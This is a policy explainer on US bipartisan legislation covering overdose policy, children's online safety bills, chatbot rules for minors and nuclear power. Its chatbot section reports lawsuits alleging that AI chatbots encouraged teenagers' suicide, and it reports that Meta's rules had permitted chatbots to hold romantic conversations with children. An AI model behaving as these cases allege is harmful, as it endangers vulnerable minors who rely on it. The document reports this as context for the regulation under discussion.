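Harm reduction means making drug use less deadly without requiring people to stop. Its tools include clean syringes, strips that detect fentanyl, and naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Naloxone has broad support in both parties, but other tools raise the old worry that protecting drug users encourages drug use. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 barely mentioned harm reduction, according to Filter. In 2022 Republicans attacked a federal harm-reduction grant after reports that it would pay for crack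 pipes, which the Biden administration denied. The Trump administration has since cut some programs meant to reduce overdoses and infections, and in April 2026 SAMHSA wrote to grant recipients about new funding limits (PBS's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025 but some worry about policy* (2026)). Ground News' *Fatal drug overdoses fall for third straight year* (2026) reports criticism of the decision to stop paying for test strips.

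Fentanyl also became part of the fight over immigration and trade. Addison McDowell, a North Carolina Republican whose brother died of a fentanyl overdose, called the drug a "bioweapon" when the House passed HALT (Allen, 2025, *House Passes HALT Fentanyl Act, Sending Bill to Trump's Desk*). At a signing ceremony with bereaved parents, Trump described the law as a blow against drug dealers and cartels, according to The Washington Times (2025).

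In 2025 Trump also declared an emergency over fentanyl to justify tariffs on Canada. That April the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency, with all 47 Democrats and 4 Republicans in favor, a gap of 92 percentage points between the parties. The vote was at least as much about trade as drugs, but it shows how far the parties could split once a president used fentanyl to support a disputed policy.

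### Did the laws match the harm?

White House economists estimated that the opioid crisis cost the country $504 billion in 2015, including the value of the lives lost. The Cures Act's treatment grants were $500 million a year, about 0.1 percent of that. Opioids killed roughly 42,000 people in 2016, so the grants came to about $12,000 per death. Medicaid and other programs spent far more on treatment than the grants did, which is why Democrats thought the dispute over Medicaid mattered more than the renewal.

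Overdose deaths kept rising for years after the first laws passed. They peaked at 112,418 in the year to August 2023 and fell to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026, or about 180 a day, according to Dasgupta. In the year to March 2026, deaths fell in 842 counties but rose in 430 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

Each party has a preferred explanation. In the 2025 debate, Earl "Buddy" Carter, a Georgia Republican, credited border security along with treatment and recovery programs. Pallone credited the programs the administration was cutting. Dasgupta examines changes in the drug supply and in how people use drugs, as well as treatment and other interventions, and warns against crediting any single cause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has not estimated how much each factor contributed.

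Total overdose deaths had already fallen to 81,313 in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). About two-thirds of the decline from the peak came before Trump returned to office and before Congress passed HALT, so neither could have caused that part. The treatment laws could have contributed, but the worst years came after them, and the latest annual toll is still higher than the roughly 63,600 deaths in 2016, the year Congress passed CARA.

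## Why do children's online safety bills win wide support and then stall?

Since 1998 Congress has passed laws on children's privacy, sex trafficking and intimate images online, and few members voted against any of them. The broadest proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 and is still not law. Members of both parties agree that children have suffered serious harm online, but they disagree about what companies should have to do. That dispute divides the House from the Senate more than it divides the two parties.

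### The record since 1998

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Congress passed it as part of a large spending law, so it never had a final vote of its own. It applies only to sites aimed at children and to sites that actually know a user is under 13. Many companies therefore banned children under 13 in their terms of service and did little to check users' ages.

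In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law on sex trafficking. Section 230 of a 1996 law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and courts had ruled that it protected Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers sold children. FOSTA removed that protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Large technology companies opposed an early draft but dropped their opposition after the sponsors narrowed it. FOSTA passed by wide margins, but its results were limited. Federal agents seized Backpage days before President Trump signed the law, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had used its new criminal provision only once. Craigslist closed its personal ads, and sex workers said they had lost safer ways to screen clients.

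Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. The Senate passed it in July 2024, together with new privacy rules for teenagers. Only Democrat Ron Wyden and Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted against it, and support differed by about 2 percentage points between the parties. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but Republican leaders never brought it to the floor.

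The Take It Down Act, by contrast, became law in 2025. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

| Measure | House | Senate | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
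| Children's privacy law, 1998 | No separate vote | No separate vote | Law |
| FOSTA, 2018 | 388–25 | 97–2 | Law |
| KOSA, 2024 | No vote | 91–3 | Died |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | 409–2 | Unanimous consent | Law |
| KIDS Act, 2026 | 267–117 | No vote | Pending |
| KOSA, 2026 | No vote | Blocked by one objection | Pending |

### Two bipartisan coalitions in 2026

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, then agreed on revisions with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. The revisions addressed Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the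 House passed the new version on June 29 under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes.

Before that vote, Blumenthal had already called the House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA instead (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Just before Congress left for the midterm campaign, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Paul objected.

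Paul's objection cannot explain the whole delay. KOSA had 76 cosponsors in June, well above the 60 votes needed for cloture, so the Senate could have passed it if the majority leader had scheduled several days of debate. But the House would still have had to accept it. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of each chamber treat KOSA's "duty of care" as a red line. Each side includes a Republican and a Democrat, with Blackburn and Blumenthal in the Senate and Guthrie and Pallone in the House, so the party gap is a poor guide to this dispute.

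### What companies would have to do

The bills use five main methods, often in combination.

| Method | What a company must do | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent listed harms | KOSA | Companies cannot be sure how much care is enough |
| Design rules | Limit features such as autoplay or messages from strangers | KOSA and the KIDS Act | Companies can invent features that the rules do not mention |
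| Age verification | Find out how old users are | State laws on pornography sites | Adults have to prove their age too |
| Parental consent | Get a parent's permission | The 1998 privacy law | The company must also verify who the parent is |
| Takedown duty | Remove particular material on request | Take It Down Act | False requests can remove lawful material |

Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compares the two main bills. The Senate's duty of care covers eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, among other harms. The House bill requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against fewer harms, namely threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices. If a recommendation system kept sending extreme dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder, regulators could ask under the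 Senate bill whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The House bill's list omits eating disorders, so a company could comply with that part of the law without addressing them.

Representatives Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a simpler rule that would ban social media accounts for anyone under 16. In September the Energy and Commerce Committee replaced the age limit in an earlier Houchin bill with a requirement that platforms get a parent's consent before processing the data of users under 16.

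Any rule that treats children differently raises the question of how companies will know which users are children. The KIDS Act does not explicitly require age checks, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that companies will check ages to avoid liability, using driver's licenses, passports or facial scans.

Facial scans sometimes misjudge age, and even a small error rate affects many adults. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are under 16, and its software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It will flag 95 of the 100 children and 45 of the 900 older users. Nearly a third of the people it flags are old enough, and they will have to show identification or lose access. The service must also scan all 1,000 faces to find the 95 children.

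### What the courts have allowed

In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

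Social media is a harder case, because children have a right to see most of what is on it. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media during a legal challenge, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In November an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14, also during a challenge. A month later a federal judge blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age. *Paxton* made it easier to require age checks for pornography but didn't settle whether a state can require them for everything else.

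### How both sides see censorship in the duty of care

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce KOSA's duty of care. Critics on the left and right both warn that the FTC could decide some subject makes children anxious, and that platforms would then hide posts about it because hiding them is safer than arguing with the government.

Fight for the Future, a progressive digital-rights group, warned that officials hostile to transgender people could say that posts about gender identity make children anxious or depressed. Transgender teenagers might then be unable to find posts by others like them. Blackburn made this fear more credible in 2023 when she told an interviewer that conservatives should prioritize protecting children from transgender influence. Her office denied that she was describing the bill.

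In 2024, when Democrats controlled the FTC, House Republican leaders had the opposite worry, that regulators could treat posts against abortion as harmful to girls' mental health. Paul asked whether platforms would have to hide news about climate change because it frightens children. After Paul's objection in 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* (Charles, 2026) presented the bill as censorship to readers of Townhall, a conservative site. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) made a libertarian version of the argument, that the duty could push platforms to suppress lawful speech.

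KOSA's sponsors reply that it regulates design, not content. In early 2024 they removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, and several LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition. The bill also lets minors search for whatever they like. The design argument works well for a feature such as autoplay, which a regulator can judge without looking at what is playing, but less well for recommendations, because whether a recommendation harms a child depends largely on what the recommended post says.

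Fear of the other party's regulators does not seem to have been decisive for Democrats on KOSA. Some progressive groups became more alarmed in 2025, when Trump removed the FTC's Democratic members, but Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, were still among the bill's strongest supporters in 2026. The censorship argument gives members of both parties a reason to vote no, but it has mattered most when members persuaded by it controlled the schedule.

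### State laws, lawsuits and lobbying

The committee's version of the KIDS Act would have overridden stricter state laws. The Guthrie–Pallone deal lets states go further, including by adopting their own duty of care. Preemption of state laws also complicates KOSA, because Blackburn has been negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine the bill with limits on state AI laws.

The change did not reassure Cantwell, who said the House bill would let companies get lawsuits thrown out, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, also thought the bill would shield companies. A company might, for example, tell a court that it had adopted the "reasonable policies" Congress asked for and so could not have been negligent. Judges may or may not accept this argument, but the families who are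 suing have reason to worry.

Companies slightly prefer the House bill. NetChoice, an industry group, called it an improvement on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime" but still thought it unconstitutional. An industry source told Roll Call that companies already know how to work under a "reasonable" standard, but the duty of care is less tested. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that total covers every subject and does not show which votes the lobbying changed.

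Companies also disagree with one another. Microsoft and Snap endorsed KOSA. Meta has promoted laws that would make app stores check ages, which would move much of the work to Apple and Google. A bill of this kind from Auchincloss and Houchin would make app stores send apps a signal of each user's age. A House subcommittee approved it in December 2025, but the committee left it out of the KIDS Act.

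### Encryption and the defense bill

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. It protects teenagers from strangers and hackers, but also stops companies from scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse. The Guthrie–Pallone deal dropped a clause stating that the KIDS Act did not require companies to weaken encryption.

The dispute is sharper over the STOP CSAM Act, sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Durbin of Illinois. It would let victims sue a platform that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosts child sexual abuse material or helps the abusers. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) explains the terms. A victim could choose between actual damages and a fixed $300,000. A court could not hold a company liable merely for using encryption, but it could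 treat encryption as evidence of motive or intent. A company could defend itself by proving at trial that it could not remove the material without compromising its encryption.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that this defense comes too late, because a small messaging service might weaken its encryption to avoid a trial. More than 100 groups that fight child exploitation and trafficking wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill. They expect the threat of lawsuits to change how companies behave. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies would respond by removing more abuse or by reading more private messages, though they could do both.

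Hawley got the bill into a proposed amendment to the Senate's version of the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that Durbin, who retires in January, was urging Congress to pass it in the session's last days. The House's defense bill does not include it. Mullin (2026), writing on December 4 in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, expected a vote on the final bill the following week and complained that a defense bill leaves little room for debate or changes. Negotiators had not published the final text by December 5.

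### Why the Take It Down Act passed

Civil liberties groups objected to the Take It Down Act too. They warned that people would send false requests to remove lawful pictures and that platforms would comply without checking. But the law covers a narrow kind of material, which a moderator can usually recognize without judging anyone's opinions. Republicans and Democrats could not easily imagine the other party using it against a political movement, although some critics feared that politicians would use it against unflattering images of themselves.

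The law also requires companies only to respond to requests about particular images, while KOSA would require them to anticipate harm to millions of users. Meta, Google, Snap and others endorsed the law, and many of them already removed such images under their own rules. Victims cannot use the law to sue a platform, because only the FTC enforces the removal duty.

Elliston Berry's story gave the law a strong public case. She was 14 when a classmate in Texas made and shared fake nude images of her, and her family struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove them, until Cruz's office intervened. But parents whose children had died campaigned just as hard for KOSA, so sympathetic victims do not explain why only one of the bills passed.

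Leadership probably decided the timing. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House let it die. A few months later, First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it and the president promised to sign it. Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. both publicly supported KOSA in December 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson still would not schedule a vote.

A later bill would address the same harm with a different remedy, by letting people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, Mollenkamp reports, but by mid-November the House had not taken it up. Both bills protect much the same people, so sympathy for victims cannot explain why they fared differently. Republicans are also divided on such lawsuits. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that in September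 Cruz blocked a separate Blackburn bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes.

### How much does social media harm teenagers?

Researchers agree that some children have suffered terribly online. They disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, *r*, so this means

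*r* = √0.004 ≈ 0.06

Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt reply that this average mixes television with Instagram and boys with girls. For girls' social media use alone, they find correlations of about 0.15 to 0.2, which explain 2 to 4 percent of the variation. These correlations are still small, and they cannot show whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use it more.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) dealt with that problem by studying Facebook's spread from college to college between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations relative to that of students at colleges that did not yet have it. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments, many of which asked people to give up social media for a while, and found an average effect of almost the same size, but he could not distinguish it from zero.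 Haidt objects that some of those breaks were too short. Experiments on individuals may also miss part of the harm, since a girl who quits Instagram on her own still goes to school with people who use it.

A small average effect can matter in a large population. Suppose 20 percent of 25 million teenagers have symptoms above the cutoff for depression, and the symptoms follow a bell curve. If everyone's symptoms worsen by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above the cutoff rises to about 22.5 percent, which adds roughly 600,000 teenagers. But the Facebook estimate is based on college students from twenty years ago, and nobody knows whether it applies to 13-year-olds on TikTok. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

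Agreement in Congress depends little on the scientific dispute over social media's effect on mental health. Opponents of KOSA talk mostly about speech and privacy, while supporters focus on particular children and companies' internal documents. The Take It Down Act would make sense even if social media had no effect on average mental health. The House's shorter list of harms also leaves out depression, anxiety and eating disorders, where the dispute is most relevant.

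Courts are likely to care more than Congress about evidence of harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had only correlations and could not show that the games caused harm. If judges see the Kids Online Safety Act as a restriction on speech, the government may need better evidence than Congress asked for.

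### Chatbots and children

Cases of children allegedly harmed by AI chatbots gave Congress a new chance to agree. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Also in August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

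In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Other bipartisan pairs have proposed milder rules. In June 2026 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on chatbot safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The KIDS Act also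 includes parental controls for chatbots.

In August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and two more chatbot bills, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. McKinney had criticized both chatbot bills as threats to speech and privacy in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote* (2026). None of these bills had become law by early December.

Chatbots may be easier to regulate than social media in one respect. Their words come from the company's own product, so the company has a harder time using Section 230 as a defense. Age checks are just as awkward, though, because adults also ask chatbots private questions about health or work. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of the bills repeat mistakes made with social media by relying on age verification and bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented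 harms. Ambrose's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, receives money from technology companies.

States have again moved first, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported in June. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets injured users sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it but vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many chatbots away from children. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators by August 2026. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found technology companies trying to word the rules to exempt some of their main products.

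## How did nuclear power regain support in both parties?

Nuclear power divided Republicans and Democrats for decades after the late 1970s, but in 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, with only 15 votes against it across both chambers. Democrats in Congress have moved further toward supporting nuclear power than Democratic voters have. Support has risen among voters in both parties since 2020, but the gap between the parties has not narrowed on most poll questions.

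Agreement on nuclear power also differs from agreement on ozone or acid rain because both parties now mostly vote to loosen the rules on a hazardous technology rather than tighten them. Many Democrats came to see nuclear power less as a hazard than as a way to address climate change, a risk that still divides the parties.

### From promotion to protest

In the 1950s, leaders of both parties promoted nuclear power. President Eisenhower signed a law in 1954 that let private companies own reactors, and in 1957 Congress limited how much those companies would owe after an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

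An anti-nuclear movement was growing by then, mostly on the left. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but Democrats proposed in their 1980 platform to retire reactors as alternatives became available. Republicans called for more reactors in their platform that year.

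The parties never split completely over nuclear power. In 1983, fiscal conservatives joined environmentalists in a 56–40 Senate vote against funding the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee. Utilities had begun canceling orders before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand for electricity had slowed, so the parties had few new plants to fight over.

### The votes in Congress

Democratic leaders returned to nuclear power gradually. In 2010 President Obama announced loan guarantees for two reactors in Georgia, and in 2020 the party's platform endorsed nuclear power for the first time since 1972. By then Congress had passed two laws with support from both parties. The Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2018 helped companies test new designs at national laboratories. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which President Trump signed in January 2019, changed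 the NRC's fees and required it to write licensing rules for advanced reactors. Ten Republicans and eight Democrats cosponsored it, according to AIP's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act*. The Senate passed it by voice vote and the House by 361–10, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA)*.

| Law | House | Senate | Party gap in the House |
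|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation capabilities act, 2018 | No recorded vote | No recorded vote | None to measure |
| Modernization act, 2019 | 361–10 | Voice vote | At most 6 points |
| Climate and tax law, 2022 | 220–207 | 51–50 | 100 points |
| ADVANCE Act, 2024 | 393–13 | 88–2 | At most 7 points |
| Budget law, 2025 | 218–214 | 51–50 | 99 points |

The two parties have supported much the same nuclear policy, even though each opposed the other's larger package. In 2022, Democrats created tax credits for existing and new reactors without any Republican votes. When Republicans cut support for wind and solar power in 2025, with no Democrats voting in favor, they kept many of the nuclear incentives, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

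The credit for existing reactors works like a price floor. If a plant meets the law's wage rules and sells power for *P* dollars per megawatt-hour, where *P* is between $25 and $43.75, its credit before inflation adjustments is

15 − 0.8 × (*P* − 25)

A plant that sells at $35 gets $7, and one that sells at $43.75 gets nothing, so the credit keeps old plants open when electricity is cheap. The incentive for new plants had achieved little by August 2026, and the Energy Department wanted Congress to increase it (Acharya (2026), in *DOE wants Congress to boost a nuclear tax credit*).

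The lopsided ADVANCE Act vote somewhat overstates the agreement, because the same bill renewed popular grants for fire departments. Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey complained during debate that the House had attached a 90-page nuclear package to a bill that nobody opposed (Congressional Record, 2024). He and Bernie Sanders cast the only two Senate votes against the combined bill, and the party gap there was about 4 points. Three months earlier, the House had passed a separate nuclear bill that supplied part of the package. That vote was 365–36, with a party gap of at most about 19 points.

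### What the ADVANCE Act changes

A company that wants to build a reactor needs a construction permit and then an operating license, or a combined license that covers both. NRC staff review the design and its environmental effects, and an independent committee of experts advises on safety. The company pays for the staff's time by the hour, so a slow review raises its costs and delays the plant.

The ADVANCE Act lowers the hourly fee the NRC charges for advanced reactors by leaving out much of the agency's overhead. It also sets deadlines for some applications. If a company wants to build an already approved design at a site that has had a reactor, the staff must finish their technical review within 18 months and the commission must decide within 25. Other provisions help the NRC hire specialists and direct it to study how companies could reuse the sites of retired fossil-fuel plants.

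The most disputed provision required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear power. Markey thought this would revive the conflict of interest that Congress had tried to end in 1974, and warned against a "Nuclear Retail Commission." Tom Carper, the Delaware Democrat who chaired the environment committee, replied that the NRC's legal duty to protect the public had not changed, and assured him that the new wording did not require the agency to weigh costs against benefits when it set safety standards. Markey also objected that negotiators had removed $225 million for communities where plants close and $100 million to clean up contaminated tribal land, and that the export provisions did too little to keep nuclear material away from weapons programs.

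### Has the gap closed among voters?

Measured support for nuclear power depends on what the poll asks. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) covers whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, a question Gallup also asked in 2015 (Riffkin (2015), in *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%*). An older Gallup question, whether people favor using nuclear power at all, appears in *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Pew Research Center has asked about building more plants and, in *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), about whether the government should encourage nuclear power. Carroll (2006), in *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy*, gives the earlier figures on plants near people's homes.

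| Position | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power | 2015 | 47% | 24% | 23 points | Riffkin |
| | 2026 | 52% | 42% | 10 points | Gallup |
| Favor using nuclear power | 2009 | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Gallup |
| | 2023 | 62% | 46% | 16 points | Gallup |
| | 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 points | Gallup |
| Favor more plants | 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 points | Pew Research Center |
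| | 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 points | Pew Research Center |
| Government should encourage it | 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 points | Pew Research Center |
| | 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 points | Pew Research Center |
| Favor a plant in their own area | 2006 | 44% | 38% | 6 points | Carroll |
| | 2026 | 59% | 40% | 19 points | Gallup |

The gap between the parties has narrowed and stayed narrower only on the question about emphasis, where Democratic support rose 18 points and Republican support rose 5. On Pew's question about more plants, support rose almost equally in both parties. On the other questions, Republican support has recently risen more, so the gap has grown.

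Even the narrow gap of 2026 is uncertain. Gallup (2026) interviewed about 1,000 people. If about 450 of them belonged or leaned to each party, the margin of error on the gap would be

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 450 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 450) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 points. Allowing for the way Gallup weights its sample raises this to roughly 8, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 points to 18.

The gaps in the two Gallup questions differ so much partly because many Republicans like nuclear power but don't want the country to emphasize it more. Wording also matters. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) found that 77 percent of each party supported turning retired coal plants into nuclear ones, but ecoAmerica is a climate advocacy group, and its question asked people to suppose that the converted plants would be cleaner and more reliable.

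Nuclear power also looks like common ground because the parties disagree so strongly about other energy sources. In Gallup's 2026 poll, they were 59 points apart on wind and 49 points apart on solar.

Only about half of Democratic voters favor more nuclear plants, yet nearly all Democrats in Congress voted for the ADVANCE Act. Cues from Democratic leaders seem to have had little effect on voters at first. Gallup's *U.S. Support for Nuclear Power Climbs to New High of 62%* (2010) found Democratic support at 51 percent just after Obama announced the loan guarantees, almost the same as the year before. Members of Congress could support nuclear power more than their voters did because few people follow reactor licensing and the bill did not choose sites for new plants. In 2026, 53 percent of Americans still opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

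### Why the parties came to agree

Concern about climate change best explains the Democrats' renewed support. Carper told the Senate that nuclear power supplies about a fifth of American electricity but nearly half of its clean electricity. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40 percent of people who favored more plants gave clean or low-carbon power as their main reason. But Democrats had worried about the climate long before 2020, so concern alone does not explain the timing. Plant closures probably made the choice between nuclear power and fossil fuels more concrete. After New York's Indian Point plant shut in 2021, the state burned more natural gas. The next year, California's Democratic legislature voted to keep the state's last nuclear plant open.

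Republicans' views had to change less than Democrats' did, since majorities of Republicans have favored nuclear power in every Gallup poll since 2001. Their leaders have also long stressed American industry and secure energy supplies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the case for both, because American utilities were buying much of their enriched uranium from Russia. In 2024 Congress banned those imports without a recorded vote in either chamber. Gallup has also found that support for nuclear power tends to rise with oil prices. Both 2026 polls took place during the conflict with Iran, when gasoline was expensive, so some of the latest support may not last.

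Jobs gave members of both parties a local reason to save existing plants. Of the country's 94 reactors, 48 are in the South, 22 in the Midwest, 18 in the Northeast and 6 in the West. When a plant closes, its town loses well-paid jobs and much of its tax base, while all taxpayers share the cost of the credits that prevent closures.

Support for nuclear power began to recover before the rush to build data centers for AI. Congress passed the first two laws years earlier, and public support was already rising by 2023. Growing demand for electricity has since given the industry rich customers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Technology companies have also backed plans to restart closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

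### Cost, waste and safety

The strongest objection today is cost, and it comes from free-market conservatives as well as environmentalists. The two Georgia reactors that Obama supported cost about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion, and the second started about seven years late. South Carolina utilities abandoned a similar project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of these losses came from construction problems after the NRC had approved the plants, so faster licensing would not have prevented them.

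The country also has no permanent place for its nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada over the state's objections, and the government later stopped work there. Used fuel still sits at plants around the country. Markey, who took part in the decision, called the choice political and said the safety questions had never been answered.

Safety remains the most common reason for opposing new plants, given by 44 percent of opponents in Pew's survey. Opinion differs more by sex than by party. Seventy-four percent of men and 44 percent of women favored more plants, a 30-point gap, compared with 17 points between the parties. A new accident could change opinion again, but the effect is hard to predict. Gallup found 57 percent support nationally both just before the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan and a year later.

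### One policy for different reasons

A Democrat can vote for a reactor law to cut carbon emissions, and a Republican can vote for it to compete with Russia and China, without either having to persuade the other about climate change. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who compared the ozone and climate treaties, calls this kind of agreement, on a decision but not on the reasons for it, "incompletely theorized."

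When the two parties support a policy for different reasons, it is more likely to become partisan than if they shared one reason, but less likely to lose all its support. Suppose each party has its own reason, and each reason has an independent 10 percent chance of collapsing within ten years. The chance that exactly one party drops out, making the issue partisan, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. The chance that both drop out is 1 percent. If both parties relied on the same reason, they would leave together, and the chance of losing both would be 10 percent.

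The nuclear tax credits fit this pattern, since they survived a change of power even though the parties disagreed about climate policy. The greater danger may be that people who support a law for different reasons will disagree about how to carry it out. Carper and Markey settled on a cautious reading of the NRC's new mission, but the next president did not have to share it.

### The dispute over the regulator's independence

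In May 2025 President Trump issued four executive orders meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its radiation standards, and criticized it for giving too little weight to the benefits of nuclear power. He also told the Energy Department to authorize some test reactors itself. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the commission. The administration had already required White House review of independent agencies' decisions.

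Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened to end cooperation on nuclear power over the firing and the White House review. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's independence in June 2026 but said rising demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The next month, a House subcommittee unanimously approved six more nuclear bills. Portuondo (2026), in *Panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills*, reported that Nieh's leadership and Republican support for a Democratic bill had won over Pallone, who warned that his support could change.

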